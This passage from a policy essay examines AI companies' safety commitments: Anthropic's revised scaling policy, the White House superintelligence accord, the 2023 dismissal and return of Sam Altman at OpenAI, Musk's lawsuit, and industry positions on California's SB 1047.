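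A letter could separate these cases by having each developer promise to stop on a fixed date if a named list of rivals signed the same promise and let inspectors check. None of these letters does this. A company that wanted a joint pause would lose nothing by signing such a letter, because the promise would have no effect until the others joined, and any company that refused would be easy to identify.

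Altman, Amodei and Hassabis are hard to judge from their signatures, because a chief executive who fears extinction may still train a larger model, as the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors predicts. Wozniak stayed consistent, but he had no AI company to slow down. Tallinn spent money in support of his view while holding shares in Anthropic.

Jacob Coxon, a lesser-known signer of *Pacing the Frontier*, was working at Anthropic when he signed it. By September 2026 he had left, and he publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of putting the race for more powerful models ahead of safety, according to ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026).

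### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company policy can be a much stronger commitment than a letter because the company has to keep its own promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined levels of danger and the protections each level required. Anthropic promised not to train or release models beyond a given level until those protections were in place. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that this meant Anthropic might have to pause development even if its competitors kept going.

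Suppose tests had found that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and Anthropic's defences against misuse and theft were three months from ready. The policy would have required Anthropic to hold the model back until they were, even if OpenAI released a similar one the next day. In the language of costly signals, this commitment tied Anthropic's hands. No court would enforce it, but breaking it would damage the company's reputation with employees and customers who had chosen Anthropic for its caution.

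In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to stop on its own. Under the new version, according to Exame, Anthropic will consider delaying development if it is ahead of its competitors and judges that continuing would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. The company also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

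The new conditions are harder for outsiders to check. Under the old policy, the main question was whether the required protections were in place. Now Anthropic has to decide whether it is ahead of its competitors and whether the extra risk is material, and even if it decides that both are true, it has promised only to consider a delay. If its competitors all did less, Anthropic could do less too and still keep its promise to match them. The regular reports do make Anthropic more transparent, but a company can disclose more about its risks while promising less about how it will respond to them.

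Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that the revision was not a U-turn.

Whether the argument is right depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. Suppose Anthropic has a 40% chance of building the first extremely capable system, and that its system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 20% for a rival's. The total risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%. If Anthropic drops out and its rivals behave exactly as before, the risk rises to 20%. But if its rivals feel less pressure and test more carefully, so that their systems' risk falls to 15%, the total risk falls to 15% too.

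The formula developed by Armstrong and his co-authors supports the second possibility. It gives an 80% chance of disaster with five equally careful teams, complete enmity and no information about capability, and a 75% chance with four teams. Anthropic's case depends on its being more careful than the others, which the formula doesn't allow for. Nobody outside the companies can measure either effect well, and Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in concluding that it should continue.

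The change also fits the race model closely. In that model, when every team's capability is public, the leading team takes precautions in proportion to its lead. Version 3.0 similarly makes a delay depend on being ahead. The 2023 promise, which lasted about two and a half years, was more impressive because it had no such condition.

Critics disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. She thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as chatbots' everyday errors. Her view implies that Anthropic lost little of value, though someone who mainly fears extinction would say it gave up its most important promise.

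Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI policy, listed version 3.0 among Anthropic's retreats, along with its enormous computing deals and its use of Claude to speed up AI research. Amodei answered with his own list of Anthropic's actions, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It includes delaying the Mythos model, filtering dangerous biology requests very aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the Pentagon. The blogger accepts that Anthropic sacrificed a lot by doing these things, but thinks other considerations forced it to act in several cases.

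Both lists can be accurate. Refusing customers costs a company revenue, so it is better evidence of conviction than a signature. But it doesn't replace a promise to stop, because a company can turn away revenue from China for years and still train its next model on schedule.

Five months after version 3.0, Amodei and Kaplan signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Anthropic gave the same reason for changing its policy. A sincere company could give this reason, but so could one that simply wanted to keep going, for as long as no common limits existed.

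### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published "MisAnthropic", a statement signed by about 80 people. They said Anthropic warns that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accused the company of weakening its safety commitments and lobbying for rules that suited it. The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", as quoted in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

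The signers included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, signed too and told potential investors to think twice. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos and one of the main voices of accelerationism, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the coalition agreed on almost nothing except that Anthropic's actions contradicted its words.

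Under Sabatier's framework, an alliance like this should be short-lived. Tegmark wants Anthropic to slow down, while an accelerationist could sign the same sentence because he thinks the warnings are insincere and wants them to stop. If Anthropic restored its promise to pause, it would satisfy people who share Tegmark's view and annoy the accelerationists.

Some signers also had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a direct competitor, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes openly released models. Exame notes that the statement names no author and contains no concrete request to investors. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert declined to sign because he found the wording too strong.

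Hendrycks also said that some organisations agreed in private but didn't sign because they feared damaging relationships or losing funding. This is what Kuran calls preference falsification, although the claim comes from the campaign's organiser and nobody has named the organisations. Many people in AI worried in 2023 that talk of extinction would make them look foolish. If Hendrycks is right, some people who cared about catastrophic risk were afraid by late 2026 to criticise the company most closely associated with the issue.

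The statement was meant to penalize Anthropic for breaking its promise. It had no visible effect on the share sale. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70–78 range it first proposed, but the statement came out only one day before trading, so it could hardly have changed that price.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman was speaking at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Alex Karp of Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence'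 accord*.

The accord calls for four layers of control in each company:

- technical controls that monitor what models can do, including in cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

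The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might later become law. Earlier that month, two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, had promised to admit outside evaluators.

The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". It names no common auditor or single way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company could therefore choose an auditor it likes and give it a narrow task. The four layers also don't set a level of danger at which a company has to stop training or hold back a model, which was the central feature of Anthropic's 2023 policy. If an auditor found a model dangerous, the company could decide for itself what to do and still comply with the accord.

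The accord did get some reluctant companies to sign. Meta was absent from the 2023 extinction statement, and Huang had compared AI to a microwave oven, but in September 2026 Zuckerberg and Huang accepted in writing that advanced models need outside checks and monitoring for biological threats. Their signatures are weak evidence that they changed their minds, because the president had invited them to the White House and wanted an agreement, and they might have lost more political favour by refusing than by signing. Huang told the meeting that trust and innovation "are not in conflict", which is close to Taneja's argument that safety and profit go together.

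The signers and their host disagreed about the accord's purpose. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". Calvin's list of Anthropic's retreats includes a comment the company made after the signing, that "you can't do safety from second place". The accord does not prevent a company that believes this from racing to stay in first.

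## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI in 2023

Under the White House accord, each company enforces the rules on itself. OpenAI had a stronger arrangement in 2023, a nonprofit board that could overrule investors and dismiss the chief executive. The board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, but he returned as chief executive five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

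### A nonprofit in control of a business

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI better than humans at most work, benefits everyone. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company to raise money from investors, who could earn profits up to a cap. The nonprofit kept control of the company.

Unlike shareholders of an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors did not elect its directors and could not replace them if returns disappointed. On the day of the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that most directors were independent, that the independent directors held no equity, and that the board's responsibility was to advance the mission. If the directors had thought a new model too dangerous to sell, they could have held it back and cost investors billions. Microsoft, the largest investor, had put in about $13 billion by early 2023.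 It targeted a return of $92 billion in its planning documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

The bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director in writing, without warning or a meeting. Early in 2023 the board had nine members, so a majority was five. Three then left: LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the investor Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd. This reduced the majority to four. The remaining directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of CSET, the Georgetown research centre.

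Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, he said under oath in October 2025, but it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He was testifying in a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against OpenAI (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it to them by disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them.

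### From 17 to 22 November

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed the document removing Altman on Thursday 16 November, according to *Mira Murati Sam Altman Musk trial ouster* (2026).

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired, and the company quickly cut off his email (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay in his job. He and several senior researchers resigned within hours. Microsoft's executives had not expected the firing.

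On Saturday, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that Altman's dismissal was caused by a "breakdown in communications" and not by malfeasance or anything to do with finances, safety or security (Axios, quoted in *Archive for November 17, 2023*, 2023). By then, investors were pressing for Altman's return. In case he did not return, Microsoft had finished the legal work within 24 hours of the dismissal for a subsidiary that could hire him, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar.

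On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati wanted them back. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch.

By Monday, Altman and Brockman had agreed to work for Microsoft, according to *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023). In a letter, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) threatened to resign unless the board stepped down. Sutskever was among them. He said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, according to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). Shear also threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

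On Tuesday, Altman and three Microsoft executives discussed possible directors by text message. Altman proposed a board of D'Angelo, software executive Bret Taylor and former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, with himself as chief executive but not a director. The old board agreed that day to rehire him, and he had returned by Wednesday 22 November.

### Why the board lost

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor.

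Microsoft's offer made it much easier for employees to leave, because having another job waiting put their income at less risk. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. Microsoft estimated that hiring the team could cost nearly $25 billion. If that covered all 770 employees, it comes to about $32 million each, so Microsoft apparently expected to compensate them for the OpenAI shares they would give up.

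Employees also stood to lose money if Altman did not return. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was arranging to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee who owned 0.01% of the company would have had a stake worth $8.6 million at that price, but it might have become almost worthless if most of her colleagues left. If Altman returned, she could sell some of it within months. The sale went ahead after he came back.

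The letter is therefore poor evidence of what employees thought about safety, or even about Altman. Some were surely loyal to him, and some were protecting their savings. Toner said in May 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they didn't support him. As in Granovetter's riot, each signature also made the next easier. Once several hundred colleagues had signed, an employee who refused would have stood out, especially if Altman was about to return.

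Other investors had no votes either, but they could finance whatever Altman did next. Sequoia, Tiger Global and Thrive reportedly pushed for his return, and Vinod Khosla had already promised to support him in or out of OpenAI.

The board made its position worse by explaining so little. Nadella said he never got a specific reason for the dismissal beyond the public statement. The directors had 52 pages of allegations, but employees and investors had nothing definite to weigh against their own interest in Altman's return. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

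Murati's role illustrates the gap between private and public positions that Kuran describes. She had supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, but as interim chief executive she worked to bring Altman back. She may have decided that the company would collapse without him, but employees who saw her support him would not have guessed that much of the evidence against him came from her.

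The directors also disagreed about what the mission required. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure that OpenAI was not in them.

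Toner's position is defensible because a nonprofit that exists for humanity's benefit has no duty to survive. But closing OpenAI would have reduced the danger only if its work had stopped or become safer. If nearly everyone had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have built similar systems for a company that answers to shareholders. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire the whole staff "changed the calculus for us", as reported in California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. The board faced the same problem as the small investor whose money others would replace, except that almost the entire company could be rebuilt elsewhere.

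### Whether the dispute was about safety

The participants' own accounts of these events are more complicated than the common description of a cautious board losing to executives who wanted to move fast. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. Testimony from Musk's lawsuit appears in Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, and in Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

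| Account | Reason for the dismissal | Link to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Board's announcement, November 2023 | Altman was not "consistently candid" with the board | No safety complaint |
| WilmerHale summary, March 2024 | Loss of trust between the board and Altman | The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development |
| Toner, testimony in 2026 | A "pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight | In 2024 she said Altman had misinformed the board about OpenAI's safety processes |
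| McCauley, testimony in 2026 | Altman was not open enough for the board's unusual structure to work | He did not tell the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT |
| Sutskever, memo in 2023 and testimony in 2026 | A "consistent pattern of lying" and setting executives against each other | He called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI" |

All five accounts are about whether the directors could believe what Altman told them. None of these people says that the board fired him to stop a particular model or because he wanted to build AI too quickly.

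The summary of WilmerHale's review is about why the old board fired Altman. It doesn't support the claim, made by an analyst quoted by CIO Dive, that the review cleared him of pushing staff to get around product safety. A board can fire someone for dishonesty whether or not the company's products are safe. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted within its discretion, though Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

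The review has weaknesses. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence but couldn't judge the investigation. But the review's finding about the board's motives matches what the old directors announced the day they dismissed Altman, and Toner's later testimony, so there is little reason to think it was invented for his benefit.

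Sutskever and Toner also don't look like members of a settled safety faction. In October 2023 Toner published a CSET paper on costly signals in AI that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her from the board. Within weeks they voted together to remove Altman. Sutskever had other grievances by then, since Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October. In an email written during the crisis and excerpted in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" over several issues. Scott described injured pride and quarrels over resources more than a clash of ideologies.

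The board's actions the following weekend are better evidence of a safety motive. Sutskever remembered a board call, on Saturday or Sunday, about a proposal that Anthropic merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was very unhappy about it, but none of the others opposed it, and Toner seemed the most supportive. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a later call, and practical obstacles soon ended the talks. Directors who cared only about Altman's honesty had many other possible successors. In the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, merging two competitors reduces the danger, so a director worried about catastrophe had a good reason to consider the merger.

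Honesty and safety were also hard to separate at OpenAI, because part-time directors who want to stop a dangerous release depend on executives to tell them about it. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go through an internal safety board. If that was true, the directors had reason to doubt anything he told them about safety. But the accusation came from Murati, and Sutskever never checked it with the company lawyer involved. He admitted in his deposition that he hadn't really known whether Altman supported or opposed the safety review, and said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

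Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and blamed misunderstandings for the events. Murati's testimony supports the directors. She said she was concerned that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

The dismissal was mainly a fight over honesty and control. At least some of the directors cared about honesty partly because they expected OpenAI to build something dangerous. Nobody had asked investors or employees to decide for or against caution, so Altman's victory doesn't show that they had considered the case for it and rejected it.

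### What Musk's lawsuit established

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had betrayed the nonprofit mission he had funded with $38 million, and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit (Ruwitch, 2026).

The trial was held in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed. The jurors concluded that any harm to Musk occurred before the legal cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to International Business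 Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk promised to appeal.

The case ended before the jurors could consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, so the court did not decide the question. Both sides went further than the verdict in their public comments. OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk said the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity.

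Musk presented himself at trial as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He also owned a rival company. Altman testified that Musk had wanted a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with his car company, Tesla, and had suggested that control might pass to his children when he died. Altman was Musk's opponent in court, but Sutskever also said that Musk's push for control had felt aggressive. Musk's ambition doesn't prove that his fear was false, because someone can want to control a dangerous technology out of fear of what others would do with it.

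The documents from the lawsuit also show what these people said about AI in private. In February 2023, a month before the pause letter, Altman texted Musk to complain about his attacks on OpenAI. Musk apologised for being hurtful but wrote that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Altman replied that he agreed. This counts against the theory that both men talked about catastrophe only for the public, but it isn't conclusive, because Altman was trying to placate a powerful critic. Altman also told Musk that OpenAI had kept Google and everyone else from getting sole control of AGI, which suggests he already saw OpenAI's participation in the race as a safety measure.

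### The new board and the safety staff

Altman's text messages with Microsoft show how much influence an investor without votes had. According to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*, Nadella objected to two possible directors because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was too risky, but Summers joined anyway. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore Microsoft's opinions.

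Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem and had wanted a board with enough "maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing. This testimony is direct evidence of what the largest investor wanted from directors after the crisis, though he was testifying on behalf of a company Musk was suing.

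The crisis led directly to a change of directors. Of the four who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed. The directors who joined in March 2024 had run large organisations or been senior company lawyers, but the board later added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on the safety of machine learning. OpenAI also adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers.

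The connection with the safety staff who left in 2024 is less certain. In May of that year OpenAI dissolved the team that worked on controlling far more capable future systems. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned that month, and Leike wrote that safety had come second to products. Within weeks, Altman announced a new safety group under his own leadership (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*).

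Leike's complaint is evidence that a disagreement over safety drove at least one departure, but it doesn't show that the events of November caused that disagreement. He might have left even if the board hadn't dismissed Altman. Sutskever said under oath that he left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company, which he named Safe Superintelligence. He estimated at trial that he still owned about $7 billion of OpenAI shares, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). A stake that large gave him a reason not to criticise the company, so his answer may be incomplete, but the claim that the failed dismissal drove him out is based on the timing of his departure.

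### The conversion of the company

In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Investors received ordinary shares instead of rights to capped profits. Microsoft's stake was about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*.

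The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns a minority of the shares but kept control through its power to appoint and replace the for-profit company's directors. A future board could still legally dismiss the chief executive over investors' objections, but it would face the same difficulty as in 2023 on a larger scale, because a mass departure of employees would destroy far more wealth. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in 2026 and was valued at $852 billion at the time of the trial.

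The Foundation's finances also give it a stronger reason to avoid such a conflict. It held about 22.5% of the company in 2026, worth roughly $190 billion at that valuation. If its directors held back a model and the company's value fell by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $19 billion that it could have spent on its other work. The directors might still think the decision was right, but it would be harder to defend.

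The nonprofit was barely active for much of this time. According to GeekWire, Nadella acknowledged in court that he knew of no full-time employees it had before March 2026, and of no grants or research it had produced. He might have missed something, but Microsoft had worked closely with OpenAI for seven years. A board with so little staff of its own would have trouble checking what executives told it about safety, and the directors had this trouble in 2023.

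OpenAI's conversion might well have happened without the crisis of November 2023, because the company needed far more capital than in 2019, and few investors will provide tens of billions of dollars for a capped return. Investors had also learned from the crisis that four directors, three of whom owned no shares, could put their money at risk in an afternoon, so they had good reason to want ordinary shares. The conversion's terms are on record, but any influence the crisis had on them is inferred from timing.

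### Effective altruism and investors' trust

Many people in technology blamed the dismissal on effective altruism, the movement that commentators had tied to the most worried investors and founders, but there is little in the trial record to support this. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, which he knew of only vaguely. The lawyer then pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, who was linked to the same funder, is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. These relationships are relevant to the proposed merger with Anthropic, but they don't establish why four directors voted as they did. Sutskever, who wrote the memo, had wanted Altman gone for a year and opposed the merger.

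Evidence about investors' opinions is even thinner. The analyst quoted by CIO Dive said that the old board's academics and technologists might have had "esoteric agendas" and that the new directors' business experience would reassure customers. He was talking about companies that buy AI, not venture partners. Effective altruism had also lost much of its standing a year earlier, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, because FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors. A venture partner who distrusted the movement in December 2023 could have been reacting to FTX's collapse or to Altman's dismissal.

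Investors' distrust seems to have been limited, since they later put enormous sums into Anthropic, whose founders had close ties to effective altruists and gave an outside trust a role in choosing directors. Investors may have learned from OpenAI to prefer safety-minded founders who run the company to safety-minded outsiders who can fire the founders. That would explain why Nadella wanted mature directors and why investors accepted the Anthropic founders' control. But Anthropic's sales growth could explain its funding just as well, since investors will accept an unusual board for a share in a very profitable company.

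## Positions on AI bills from SB 1047 to federal preemption

OpenAI's directors needed the cooperation of employees and investors, but a state can fine a company even if both groups would prefer to ignore the rules. Bills are also better than open letters for comparing what technology leaders want, because they specify who must do what and the consequences of not complying. In 2024, California's SB 1047 led many of these leaders to take a position for or against it.

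### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations and cost more than $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

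The developer of such a model would have had to:

- protect it from theft and be able to shut it down
- write a safety plan before training began, follow it, and publish a version without trade secrets
- test the model before release, and not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm"
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

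SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

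The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and required cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

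### How the bill changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between 5 June and 22 August. The August changes removed a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and criminal penalties for lying to the state, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The amended bill gave some of the division's powers to an existing state agency, and a nine-member board would approve the agency's regulations.

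Letters from before August are therefore a poor guide to the final bill. The most detailed is the one that Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener on 2 August. The final text dealt with several of its objections:

| Objection on 2 August | Final text |
|---|---|
| Company officers must certify risks under penalty of perjury | Civil penalties only |
| The fine-tuning rule has no minimum cost | Minimum of $10 million |
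| Developers must give "reasonable assurance" of safety, which is vague | Developers must take "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard |
| The shutdown rule covers models outside the developer's control | Covers only models the developer controls |
| Rivals could get confidential reports through a public records request | Exempts safety plans and audit reports from public records law |

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 and the Senate passed it 29 to 9, as Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in late August.

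### Who took which side

The startup accelerator Y Combinator organised a letter against the bill from more than 140 technology companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The companies claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024) replied on 1 July that this was a scare tactic, because perjury means knowingly lying under oath, not making an honest mistake. He was right about the law. Andreessen Horowitz made the complaint more carefully, arguing that officers would struggle to know which unlikely disasters they had to mention. The August amendments removed the criminal penalty anyway.

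Meta objected in June that SB 1047 set "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and made unrealistic demands on open-source developers, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google said the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). OpenAI (2024) wrote on 21 August that it supported the goal of safe frontier models but that the federal government should regulate them.

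Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of small companies against market leaders who wanted rules to keep out competitors. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* points out that both investors had stakes in OpenAI, and that no Big Tech company publicly backed the bill. This lack of support makes it seem unlikely that the market leaders designed the bill to protect themselves.

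Elon Musk supported SB 1047, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, Joseph Gordon-Levitt sign letter in support of AI* (2024). The bill would have applied to his company xAI as soon as it trained a large enough model, so he had a possible business reason to oppose it. It would also have applied to OpenAI, which Musk was suing at the time. Still, his position matched what he had said about AI for a decade, and it is better evidence of his views than his signature on the pause letter.

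Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. It mainly worried that a new regulator would prescribe safety practices when nobody yet knew which ones worked, and would punish companies before any harm had occurred. A month later, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what it had asked for. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its drawbacks but was "not certain of this".

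In the same letter, Anthropic said it expected serious misuse of AI to become possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. It liked the requirement that every large developer adopt a safety plan and be honest about it. It still disliked the short deadline for reporting incidents, the duties on cloud companies, and the whistleblower protections, which it thought people could abuse.

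Anthropic already had a safety plan, so complying with the bill would have cost it less than a rival without one. But OpenAI and Google also had plans and opposed the bill, so this can't fully explain Anthropic's support. That support did set Anthropic apart from its closest competitors, but less than it may seem, because the company had first helped to reduce the state's power to act before a disaster.

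Some employees disagreed with their companies. In September about 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter endorsing the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signers and cited a report that 37 of them worked for companies that opposed it. Those 37 took the largest risk because they publicly contradicted their employers, while former employees and Anthropic staff had less to lose. The signers were self-selected and a tiny share of the workforce, so we can't infer from the letter what most people at these companies thought.

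### Whether the bill would have hurt start-ups

Andreessen Horowitz argued that even young AI companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training, citing the many that had raised more than that from investors. But the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of training a single model, and companies also spend the money they raise on salaries, failed experiments and running their products. A start-up that raised $150 million and spent $40 million of it training its largest model would have had no duties under the bill, nor would one that spent $2 million fine-tuning somebody else's model.

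The firm also warned that small companies would soon cross the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, because the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year. It compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s that would treat a modern smartphone as a supercomputer. This is a good objection to a limit on computing power alone, but the bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, a minimum that rose only with inflation. As chips get cheaper, training a model with 10^26 operations will eventually cost less than that, and the bill would then not have covered it.

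After the amendments, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* objected that a state agency could revise the bill's definitions. Starting in 2027, the agency could change the threshold for computing operations, but the final text gave it no power to lower the dollar thresholds. The coalition also called the harms "entirely theoretical", an objection that no amendment could have resolved.

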